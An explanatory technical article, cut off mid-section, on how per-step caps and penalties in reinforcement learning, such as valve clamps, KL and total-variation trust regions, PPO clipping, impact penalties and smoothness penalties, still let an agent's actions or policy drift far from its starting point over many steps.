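# Cumulative drift under per-step limits on action change

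## What a per-step limit on change is

Engineers often put a *per-step limit* on an AI agent, which is a cap or penalty on the change between one step and the next. For example, they may cap how far a robot arm moves on a single command or how far one round of training shifts a language model, or they may deduct reward when an agent disturbs its surroundings. An agent can obey the limit at every step and still end up far from where it began, because small changes add up. *Displacement* is the distance between where the agent started and where it is now, and *cumulative drift* is a large displacement that comes entirely from steps within the limit.

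Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training systems that make decisions one after another. In the basic loop that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an *agent* acts on an external *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in the simplest case reveals the whole *state* of the environment, and picks an *action*. A *reward* function scores the action in that state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Since many policies involve chance, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, define a policy π as a function that assigns a probability, π(a | s), to each action *a* in each state *s*.

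*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. Every five minutes, it takes in 21 quantities for each cooling unit, including temperature, humidity, energy use and the weather, and outputs a valve opening between 0% (closed) and 100% (fully open). The state is the condition of the room and the equipment, the action is the valve opening, and the policy is a neural network that maps the state to the action. The reward drops when the temperature strays from its target and when energy use exceeds a threshold. The controller has so far run only in "shadow" mode, in which the software logs recommended openings for 104 units without executing them, so its effect on comfort and energy use in a working building is still unknown.

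### Limits on the action, the policy and the world

The simplest limit applies to the action. With *a*ₜ for the action at step *t* and Δ for the largest permitted change, it reads

$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \Delta$$

Ali and colleagues set Δ to ten percentage points. If the valve stands at 20% and the network outputs 60%, the software passes on 30% and leaves the rest of the move for later steps. They measure change from a *reference point*, which is the last command the valve executed, whether the network or the building's older control system issued it. The reference point therefore moves with the valve.

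A policy can change while the valve stands still. In the second version of the hotel system, a computer on site retrains the network every night on recorded data, and by morning the same room temperature may lead to a different opening. To limit that kind of change, a designer needs a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

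$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In words: draw outcomes from *p*, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under *p* than under *q*, and average. The other is the *total variation*, which is half the summed difference in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation also equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose that in some state the old policy opens the valve a little with probability 0.5 and holds it with probability 0.5, and that a night's training shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The total variation is 0.1. The KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions. In natural logarithms, it is about 0.0204 from old to new and about 0.0201 from new to old. If training instead removes holding altogether, the total variation rises to 0.5, but the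 KL divergence from old to new is infinite, because the old policy sometimes holds the valve and the new one never does.

In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) prefer total variation for comparing language models, partly because it always lies between 0 and 1 and a bound on it also bounds the change in any test score. They explain that practitioners nonetheless default to KL divergence because it can be calculated token by token. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Total variation can't be broken down this way, but it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. KL divergence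 doesn't satisfy this inequality, so a policy's displacement in KL can exceed the sum of its steps.

Schulman and colleagues connect the two measures through the inequality TV² ≤ KL, which means that a KL cap of 0.01 in some state keeps the total variation there at 0.1 or less. They use KL to define a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one to be allowed as the next update. Their training method, TRPO, solves this problem at each update:

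$$\max_\theta\; L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le \delta$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, *L* for an estimate of the new policy's performance from the old policy's data, and δ for the size of the trust region. The bar marks an average over the states that the old policy visits. In the underlying theory, the cap applies in every state, but that would mean too many constraints to solve, so Schulman and colleagues capped the average instead. A big change in a rarely visited state can therefore fit under the cap.

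Limits on the world work differently, since the agent's own behaviour enters only through its effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form for an *impact penalty*:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Under an impact penalty, the agent receives the reward that the designer specified, minus a penalty that grows with the distance *d* between the actual state and a *baseline* state *b*ₜ, scaled by λ. Designers add this penalty because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. The reward for the hotel controller might include room temperature and energy but omit the pressure in the pipes that other floors share, and a general penalty for disturbing things partly makes up for the omission. One of several ways to define *d* is to count how many future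 states the agent has made unreachable compared with the baseline, which penalizes irreversible changes most. An impact penalty works as a per-step limit when its baseline restarts from the previous state at each step, and comes closer to limiting displacement when the baseline runs from the initial state.

### Hard caps and penalties

A hard cap rules out changes above a certain size, while a penalty allows any change but reduces the reward for it. The hotel controller has both. Its reward includes a deduction proportional to |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|, which discourages large moves, but the network will still learn to output a forty-point jump if the gain in comfort outweighs the deduction. The ten-point clamp then reduces the jump to ten points. Ali and colleagues kept every learnable parameter out of the clamp, so training cannot loosen it. The driver-assistance system openpilot follows the same principle.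 Its maker, comma.ai, says in the blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that a separate device between the software and the car limits the steering and speed commands, and that this protection does not depend on the neural network.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a small example to show why a penalty may be unable to replace a cap. The problem is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some level ε less than 1. The solution is the point where sin *x* equals ε. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. For any coefficient *c* below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit as badly as possible, and for any *c* above 1 it is at 0. If *x* is the size of a change, the penalty yields either the largest change available or none, and no coefficient gives the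 moderate change that the cap allows. Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it takes work. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that set at least half of a neural network's parameters to zero, while a method that handles the constraint directly needs one.

They object only to some uses of penalties. A penalty suits a soft preference, and limiting valve wear is plausibly one, because some wear is worth accepting for a comfortable room. Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, and a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

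Schulman and colleagues also chose a cap for TRPO for a practical reason, which was to let training take larger steps. Their theory had first led to a penalty with a coefficient of 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest *advantage* (how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state) and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With the hotel controller's γ of 0.98, the coefficient is 9,800 times the largest advantage, so large that the policy would hardly move.

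Some methods fall between a cap and a penalty. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses the physical limits of an aircraft's actuators to set a threshold for changes in its control commands, then raises the penalty weight whenever a change exceeds the threshold and lowers it otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO, reduces the incentive for large changes but does not cap them. It clips the ratio between the new and the old probability of an action to a narrow band around 1, so that pushing the ratio further out brings no further gain. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits only the incentive. Neither the ratio nor the KL divergence has a ceiling, and a PPO update can overshoot the band. Ali and colleagues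 describe one term in the hotel system's nightly training as a trust region, but it is a penalty on the new policy for departing from the deployed policy's valve openings.

### Why designers limit each step

For physical machines, the plainest reason to limit how much an action can change per step is wear. Reinforcement learning policies tend to jitter, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that oscillating commands can sharply shorten the life of components and, in severe cases, create safety problems. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that a building's walls and water loops store heat and respond slowly, so frequent switching can increase energy use and wear while barely affecting the temperature in the short run. In *Higher-Order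 Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025) penalized abrupt changes in action in a simulated two-zone heating and cooling system and report 60% fewer equipment switching events.

Limits on the policy have more to do with data, because a training algorithm evaluates a candidate policy using data collected under the old one. The estimate *L* in TRPO assumes that the new policy will meet the same states as often as the old one did, which is nearly true for a tiny change but becomes less accurate as the change grows. Records from a hotel whose valves stayed around 40% provide little information about rooms with the valves at 90%. Ali and colleagues encountered this problem when they replayed sixty days of hotel data through an early form of their nightly training, before they had added the penalty for departing from the deployed policy and some corrections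 to the value estimates. The resulting policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller.

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) saw something comparable in language models. They collected answers to a fixed set of 1,000 prompts and trained two small models on that one batch for many more updates than the usual four or so. Performance rose quickly and levelled off early, while the probabilities of individual tokens moved far from their starting values. But the experiment also counts against tight limits. They found that a batch often had enough useful signal for dozens of updates, and that tightening the KL constraint lowered the models' best performance without preventing the later degradation.

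The remaining reason for a per-step limit is that it allows time to notice and correct a mistake. The openpilot documentation page *Safety* requires that the car never alter its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Under the industry standards it follows, the steering needs 0.9 seconds at its maximum permitted effort to move the car one metre sideways. This helps only if the driver is watching, so the same page requires an alert driver. The hotel system uses an automatic check instead of a driver, which returns the controller to shadow mode if comfort violations become too frequent. Such a check has more time to act when a valve moves ten points at a time than when it can slam shut in a single step.

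### What the limits leave open

All of these reasons concern the single step. Wear depends on how abruptly the valve moves, the reliability of the data depends on how far one update strays from the policy that produced them, and the driver's chance to react depends on how fast the car swerves. None of these reasons requires the valve, the policy or the car to stay near its starting point. Often the designer wants it to move away, since a policy that never left its starting point would have learned nothing. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) presents it as an advantage of its trust region that the constraint does not bias the final solution of the policy-improvement step.

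A per-step limit on actions, policies or effects on the world does not by itself set a fixed bound on the total change, so it can't be relied on to keep an agent close to a known safe starting point. A cap of Δ on each step allows a displacement of up to *n*Δ after *n* steps, and that figure grows for as long as the agent runs. The hotel's clamp lets a valve go from fully closed to fully open in 50 minutes. If the policy that drifted by up to 90 points had been in control, the clamp would have delayed a 90-point change by about 45 minutes but not prevented it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem within a single generated text, where checking the divergence at each token in isolation misses what has built up over the earlier tokens.

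## Step size, path length and displacement

The hotel valve's 50-minute trip from closed to open is one case of a general rule, which holds for anything whose positions have a distance between them. Write *x*₀ for the starting point, *x*ₜ for the position after *t* steps and *d* for the largest step allowed. *Path length* is the sum of the sizes of all the steps, including those that later steps undo:

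$$L_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert$$

Displacement is then *D*_T = ‖*x*_T − *x*₀‖. By the triangle inequality, the distance from *x*₀ to *x*₂ is at most the first step plus the second. The distance from *x*₀ to *x*₃ is then at most that sum plus the third step, and carrying on to step *T* gives

$$D_T \le L_T \le T d$$

Both inequalities become equalities when every step has the full size *d* and points in the same direction. The displacement is then exactly *Td*, so no smaller bound follows from the cap alone.

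### Straight lines, random walks and reversals

Displacement can also be much smaller than path length. If the valve alternates between 40% and 50% on every command for a day, it makes 288 moves, covers 2,880 points and finishes where it began. Path length is the better guide to wear, but it does not show whether the valve is still near its original setting.

Random steps typically produce a displacement between zero and the full path length. Suppose each of *T* steps has size *d* and an independent, uniformly random direction. The squared displacement is the sum of the squared step sizes plus a cross term for every pair of steps. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared displacement is *Td*², and a typical displacement is about *d*√*T*. A valve that starts at 50% and moves one point up or down at random will typically be about 10 points from its starting position after 100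 commands. If it moved one point in the same direction each time, it would reach the end of its range after 50 commands.

A small bias changes this picture. If a step has mean μ and standard deviation σ along some direction, the expected squared displacement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_T^2] = \mu^2 T^2 + \sigma^2 T$$

The random part of the displacement is larger at first, and the part due to bias exceeds it after about (σ/μ)² steps. For a valve that goes up a point with probability 0.55 and down a point with probability 0.45, that happens after about 100 commands, or a little over eight hours. A dozen commands would include, on average, six or seven moves up and five or six down, so an engineer watching them would have no reason to suspect a bias.

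Something like this happens when developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during training. Although individual updates looked noisy, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation in over 70% of the weights in their main run. They found similar results across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The good fit is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a line often fits an unbiased random walk moderately well too. Their extrapolation test is more convincing. They drew a line from the initial weights through those at step 300 and extended it without further training. The extrapolated models kept improving on a mathematics benchmark until the line reached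 about step 900, which would be very unlikely if the later steps had pointed in random directions. Growth in proportion to *T*, the worst case, is therefore also realistic.

Path length and displacement are easily confused when working out such growth rates. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, study a model that repeatedly revises its own work, and they measure drift from the initial model to catch large total changes made up of individually acceptable ones. They derive a bound on drift that they say grows with the square root of the number of cycles when changes in quality average zero. Square-root growth requires summing the signed changes, but their derivation sums the absolute sizes. That sum grows linearly even when the changes cancel. For example, a normally distributed change with mean zero and standard deviation σ still has an average absolute size of about 0.8σ.

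### What a per-step limit does guarantee

Turned around, the inequality gives a minimum time:

$$T \ge D/d$$

As long as the cap works, a displacement of *D* takes at least *D*/*d* steps, whatever the agent is trying to do and however badly its network malfunctions. Someone who checks every *m* steps will therefore find at most *md* of change since the last check. If hotel staff check the valve every 15 minutes, it can have moved at most 30 points between checks. They need to compare it with its original opening. If they compare it only with the previous check and accept any change up to 30 points, they are applying a larger per-step limit, and the drift can still accumulate.

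The same guarantee applies to training across many machines, some of which generate data with an outdated copy of the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves that if the copy is never more than *m* updates old, the mean squared distance between its parameters and the current ones is at most *m*² times the mean squared update. Taking square roots gives *md* again, where *d* is now the root-mean-square update size rather than a hard cap on each update.

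Whether *md* is small enough depends on the use. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs of a language model that differed only in whether they refreshed the data-generating copy after every update or after every eight. With a refresh after every update, the benchmark score stayed near 0.30. With a refresh after every eight, it peaked near 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. Two runs can't establish a safe interval. The number of updates also did not fully determine the gap between the copies, because the software that generated text and the software that trained the model could assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

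### How total variation and KL divergence accumulate

The limit on a policy's cumulative drift depends on how one measures the steps. Because total variation obeys the triangle inequality, *n* updates that each change the action probabilities in a given state by at most *v* change them by at most *nv* in total, and never by more than 1. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021) relies on this bound to train on data from several earlier policies. If each policy is within 0.05 of the one before, a new policy is within 0.2 of the policy four updates back, and data from that older policy remain usable. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive an improvement guarantee for a similar method. The guarantee includes a penalty that no choice of the next update can reduce, so they recommend keeping the stored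 policies close to one another.

The ceiling of 1 on total variation gives limited protection against drift, because two policies that never choose the same action are already at 1, however far apart their actions are. For example, if one policy always opens the valve to 20%, a policy that always opens it to 25% and one that always opens it to 95% are both at total variation 1 from it.

KL divergence accumulates faster. Suppose the network outputs a mean opening μ and the controller draws the actual opening from a Gaussian (normal) distribution around it with a fixed standard deviation σ. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the divergence between two such policies, which for a single valve is

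$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\mu' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is a squared distance. If *n* updates, each with divergence *k*, move the mean in the same direction, the mean ends up *n* times as far away and the total divergence is *n*²*k*. In *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019), the limit for TRPO is an average of 0.01 per update. With *k* = 0.01 and a standard deviation of five percentage points, the figures for the valve are:

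| Updates | Shift in mean opening (points) | Sum of the KL steps | KL from the start | Total variation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 70.7 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |

After 100 updates, the policy's mean opening has risen from 20% to about 91%, though each update moved it by less than one percentage point. The KL divergences of the individual updates add up to 1, which is a hundredth of the divergence between the starting and final policies. The sum would be right on average if the updates went in random directions, because the expected squared distance would then grow in proportion to *n*. Adding up KL figures from a training log to estimate displacement therefore in effect assumes a random walk. With a limit of *k* per update, reaching a divergence of *K* takes at least √(*K*/*k*) updates,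 rather than the *K*/*k* that adding up the steps would suggest, so at 0.01 per update a policy can reach a divergence of 1 after ten updates.

TRPO updates usually use most of their allowance, for reasons Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) explain in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*. The practical algorithm replaces the performance estimate with a linear function and the KL limit with a quadratic one. A linear function has its maximum on the boundary of such a region, so the algorithm first tries the largest permitted step and shrinks it only if a check on the actual divergence or the estimated gain fails. The limit of 0.01 is also an average over states, so individual states can exceed it. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* recorded the largest divergence in a sample of states and found that it exceeded TRPO's limit by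 up to two orders of magnitude. In such a state, one update can produce as much change as the table shows over ten updates.

### Is there a triangle inequality for KL divergence?

For Gaussian distributions there is a relaxed one. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, prove that if two successive small steps have divergences ε₁ and ε₂, the divergence from start to finish is at most about

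$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2} = (\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2})^2$$

The square roots of the divergences add up roughly as distances do. Two equal steps give 4ε, which matches *n*²*k*. The earlier bound in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) allowed 8ε. Xiao and colleagues also show that their bound is the best possible.

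For two steps of exactly 0.01, however, the maximum is 0.0428, slightly more than 0.04. This maximum occurs when the mean stays fixed and the distribution narrows at each step. At 0.01 per update, the variance can shrink by a factor of about 1.21 each time. The formula for Gaussian divergence then gives a total of about 2 after ten updates, compared with 1 for a moving mean, and more than 100 million after 100 updates. The valve's average opening would not have changed. The policy would only have stopped varying around it, which hampers further learning but may not affect the hotel's occupants. A large KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how far the valve has moved unless the change in variance is also known.

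A stricter per-step limit makes *n*²*k* a true upper bound. The limit comes from work on differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) use Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number α > 1 that approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. They prove that if changing one person's record changes an algorithm's output distribution by at most ρα, measured this way for every α, then changing *n* records changes it by at most *n*²ρα. The proof changes one record at a time and applies a modified triangle inequality at each stage, so it also applies to a chain of policy updates. Gaussians of fixed variance reach the bound exactly. Gaussians that narrow at each step violate the condition, because their Rényi divergence becomes infinite once α is large enough.

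Without such a condition, and outside the Gaussian family, the total divergence after two steps can exceed any fixed limit. Suppose a policy takes some action once in a thousand times. An update can cut that to about once in 22 million at a divergence of less than 0.01. A second update, also within 0.01, can push the probability so close to zero that the divergence from the first policy to the third is about 220. The rarer the action is at the start, the larger this total can be, without limit. The total variation distance between the first and third policies is only 0.001, so KL divergence gives the more useful warning if the rare action is an emergency response.

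Because the total can grow this quickly, a guarantee over many updates requires each update to be very small. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the older Gaussian inequality to extend a safety guarantee from one update to two, and finds that for *n* updates the trust region must shrink faster than *n* grows. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, keeping the total below *K* for *n* updates in one direction requires a limit of *K*/*n*² on each. For example, staying within 0.01 for 100 updates requires a limit of 0.000001 per update. Since small trust regions also slow down training, the paper aims only for robustness over one or two steps.

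### Probability ratios multiply

The probability ratios that PPO clips compound like interest. If the probability may rise by 20% per round, then after *n* rounds it can be

$$p_n = p_0 \times 1.2^n$$

A probability of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 after one round, about 0.006 after ten and 0.85 after 37, and it could reach 1 on the 38th. Most of the absolute change comes at the end. The action gains about half a percentage point over the first ten rounds, so someone monitoring the policy by total variation would see almost nothing until late in the process.

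*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training language models, treats this cap as too tight. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 faces no effective limit. The system therefore raises the upper threshold so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase faster. Both views of the 20% limit are reasonable, because it holds back a rare token within one update, but 26 updates in the same direction can take that token from 0.01 to near certainty.

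The count of 38 rounds assumes that only the rising action has to respect the limit. If every action's probability must stay within 20% of its previous value, the rising action's probability does not exceed 0.95 until round 45, because once it passes one half on round 35, the other actions' combined share can fall by at most a fifth per round. Yang and colleagues show in *Stale but Stable* that the total variation per round under this stricter rule is at most half the permitted change in the ratio, or 0.1. PPO does not enforce the rule, because its clipping depends only on the sampled action.

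Clipping also doesn't reliably enforce the limit for that one action, so neither 38 nor 45 is a guaranteed minimum for PPO. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, Wang and colleagues found that standard PPO, with ten passes over each batch of data, consistently broke the 20% bound. A version with a single pass stayed within the bound but learned a worse policy. They attribute the standard version's better performance to its estimates of future reward, which improve with more passes, rather than to the size of its policy steps. If they are right, a developer might be able to keep the steps small and recover the performance by training the reward estimator for longer.

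### When drift stays bounded

Displacement can stop growing even though the bound *Td* keeps increasing. The simplest case is when the set of possible actions is bounded. A valve can't open beyond 100%, for example, so its displacement never exceeds 100 percentage points. This limit seldom helps much, because it is the full range that the designer was worried about. It also doesn't limit the cumulative effects of the actions, such as the total energy the valve wastes.

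A pull towards a fixed point gives a tighter bound. Let *e*ₜ be the valve's distance from a home position of 40%. Suppose that on each command the controller first reduces this distance to a fraction ρ of its value and then lets the network move the valve by up to *d*. Starting from home,

$$e_{t+1} \le \rho\, e_t + d \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_t \le \frac{d}{1-\rho}$$

With *d* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the valve always stays within 20 points of home, between 20% and 60%. With ρ = 0.9 the formula allows 100 points, which is no restriction. The reduced range is a drawback of the stronger pull at ρ = 0.5 on a hot day, when guests may need the valve at 90%. The bound also holds only if the home position is fixed, rather than reset to wherever the valve last stood.

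Sahoo and colleagues derive a similar ceiling for a model that revises its own work, assuming that each cycle carries over only part of the previous drift. In their experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Average drift rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles at around 0.35 to 0.40, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. This fits their theory but doesn't confirm it, because three of the four components of their drift index can't exceed 1 by construction, and they stopped any task whose index crossed the threshold. They also report in one place that 91.5% of tasks converged and in another that 72.5% did not.

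Shrinking the steps can also limit drift, if they shrink fast enough. Suppose the limit on the *k*-th command is 10/*k*² points, which allows 10 points, then 2.5, then 1.1. The limits add up to 10π²/6, so the valve can never drift more than about 16.4 points. A limit of 10/*k* also shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the steps it allows is unbounded. The total allowance reaches 100 points after 12,367 commands, or about 43 days. The first schedule is impractical for running a valve, since within an hour the limit falls to 0.07 points and the controller can no longer respond to the weather. It makes more sense for a training process that is supposed to settle down. Even there it conflicts with the Robbins–Monro conditions for learning from noisy data, which require the step sizes to have an infinite sum so that the process can reach a good solution however far away it is.

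KL limits have to fall even faster. For a Gaussian policy of fixed variance, KL divergence is proportional to the squared change in the mean, so a KL limit that falls as 1/*k*² lets the mean move by an amount that falls only as 1/*k*, and the total movement allowed is unbounded. A limit that falls as 1/*k*⁴ keeps the total finite.

The last condition is a short horizon. If the agent stops after *T* steps, its total drift is at most *Td*, which may be small enough to accept. A trial of three commands can move the valve by at most 30 points. A hotel retrains its network every night, limits each night's change to a total variation of 0.05, and returns to the original network every week. Its policy is never more than 0.35 from the original in any state. This limit depends on returning to the original, because a new week of training that starts from last week's network continues the same path.

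## When a penalty makes it cheaper to split a change into small steps

Unlike a cap, which treats all steps below it the same, a penalty applies to every step, so in principle many small steps could add up to a large penalty. Whether they do depends on how the penalty grows with step size.

Suppose the hotel valve opens by 10 percentage points in total, in 1, 10 or 100 equal steps. If a step of *x* points costs φ(*x*), then covering a distance *D* in *n* equal steps costs

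$$C(n) = n\,\varphi(D/n)$$

| Charge for a step of *x* points | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: *x*² | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Absolute: *x* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Thresholded: the excess of *x* over 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating: 1 − e^(−*x*) | 1.0 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The squared penalty is convex, which here means that halving a step at least halves its penalty, so splitting a change never raises the total. That total is *D*²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so an agent with enough time can move any distance with almost no total penalty. The thresholded penalty is also convex and is even more lenient, because an agent can move any distance with no penalty at one point per step. The flight controller that raises its penalty weight only when a command changes by more than a threshold works roughly this way.

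The absolute penalty is the same whether or not a change is split. The saturating penalty favours a single jump, since ten small steps incur over six times the penalty of one large one. But it hardly deters the jump, because the penalty is less than 1 whether the valve moves 10 points or 90.

Equal steps are a fair test for the squared penalty because they give the lowest total penalty for covering a distance in a given number of steps. Under the saturating penalty, the total is lowest when the whole distance is covered in one step and the remaining steps make no change.

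### How long an agent would wait

If waiting cost nothing, an agent facing the squared penalty would take infinitely many steps. Usually waiting does cost something, since the room stays too warm until the valve arrives. Let *c* be the loss on each step until then. The total cost and the number of steps that minimizes it are

$$C(n) = \frac{D^2}{n} + cn, \qquad -\frac{D^2}{n^2} + c = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; n^* = \frac{D}{\sqrt{c}}$$

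For the 10-point change, the optimal number of steps is one if the delay penalty *c* is 100 per step, ten if it is 1, and a hundred if it is 0.01. The optimal step size is √*c*, whatever the total distance. If the designer multiplies the change penalty by a weight λ, the step size becomes √(*c*/λ), so quadrupling λ halves the agent's speed but doesn't change where it ends up.

A strong enough penalty may keep the agent from starting the move, but only if the gain ends before it outweighs the penalty. Suppose the agent gains only 0.01 per command from being at the new opening and weighs all future commands equally. The move is then worthwhile when more than 10 commands remain under the thresholded penalty, 101 under the saturating one, 200 under the squared one and 1,001 under the absolute one. With a command every five minutes, the gain must last more than about 17 hours to outweigh the squared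 penalty and about three and a half days to outweigh the absolute one.

All four penalties apply only while the action is changing, so a lasting gain in reward eventually exceeds the total penalty. If the agent discounts later rewards, however, even a permanent gain has a finite total value, and a large enough squared or absolute penalty can keep the agent from ever making the change.

### CAPS and the unsquared difference

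Most action penalties in use come from efforts to stop robots from shaking. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely copied one called conditioning for action policy smoothness, or CAPS. It changes the objective that training maximizes from *J* to

$$J - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert_2 - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert_2$$

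The temporal term, with weight λ_T, compares the actions in successive states. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, compares the action in a state with the action in a slightly perturbed copy of that state, so that sensor noise does not cause abrupt changes in action. The double bars denote Euclidean distance. Both terms enter the training objective directly rather than through the reward, so the policy does not learn to choose actions now that would reduce these terms later, as it would with a reward penalty. Training still favours patterns of actions that keep the terms small.

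Mysore and colleagues penalize the distance between consecutive actions without squaring it. For a valve, that distance is the absolute change in its setting, so the 10-point change incurs a total penalty of 10 however many steps it is split into. In general, the total penalty is the length of the path the actions take, which by the triangle inequality is never less than the distance from the first action to the last. Attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty, also sums absolute changes.

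In simulation, Mysore and colleagues added CAPS to four training algorithms on four standard tasks, with 11 trained agents for each combination. Actions became smoother every time, but reward sometimes fell. On a pendulum swing-up task, one algorithm's roughness score fell from 43.9 to 5.9 (in thousandths), while its average reward worsened from −153 to −173.

In drone flights, the CAPS controllers drew 4.9 amps, compared with 22.9 for an earlier neural controller whose designers had tuned its reward for smoothness. The CAPS controllers had a larger tracking error, at 9.3 degrees per second against 5.2, but Mysore and colleagues considered the larger error acceptable for flight.

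In the drone work, controllers trained only to track the pilot's commands and act smoothly used little throttle, but real flight needed a baseline thrust of roughly 30% to hold the drone up. The team had to add a separate reward for minimum thrust. This bears on drift because a penalty on differences between actions does not depend on their overall level.

### Squared differences and the chain argument

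Later papers often square the difference. *L2C2* (2022) even writes the CAPS distance as half the squared difference between the two mean actions. Squaring may matter little for suppressing jitter, but it matters a great deal for drift because it reduces the total penalty for the hundred-step change from 10 to 1.

In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) use only the squared temporal term and raise its weight steadily from zero during training. Their method reduced the roughness score by an average of 63% across five simulated tasks and two algorithms. The largest improvement was on a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO, where the score fell from 1.46 to 0.13 and total reward rose from 1,411 to 2,973.

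The gradual increase in weight appears to matter. With a different algorithm on the same robot, applying the full weight from the start lowered the reward from 3,656 to 2,572, while increasing it gradually raised the reward to 4,251. In a test with a real robot arm and 36 targets, the gripper stayed within 10 cm of the target for a second in 72% of trials, compared with 50% for CAPS and 8% for unsmoothed PPO.

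*L2C2* makes an argument that would, if it held in general, rescue the squared penalty as a limit on drift. The temporal term ties each action to the next, these ties form a chain along the whole trajectory, and the chain therefore keeps the policy close to a stationary one. This is right for short trajectories or very strong penalties. But if the squared changes over *n* steps add up to *S*, the largest possible displacement is

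$$D = \sqrt{nS}$$

When *S* is 1, the valve can move about 3 points in 10 steps, 10 points in 100 steps, and across its full range in 10,000 steps.

Ahn and colleagues prove a two-link version of the chain argument. When two states can lead to the same next state, the expected squared difference between their actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. The bound covers only states that share a next state, so it does not by itself explain why their controllers tolerate sensor noise without a spatial penalty. To explain this, they also hypothesize that nearby states often lead to the same next states. In their tests, the controllers were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except with one algorithm on one task. For states *k* steps apart, the bound grows as *k*², so it only loosely limits the difference between actions at the two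 ends of a long trajectory.

### Charging for changes in speed

Some methods deliberately let steady movement through. Ahmed and colleagues, whose smoothed controllers switched heating and cooling equipment less often, compared three penalties on the reward:

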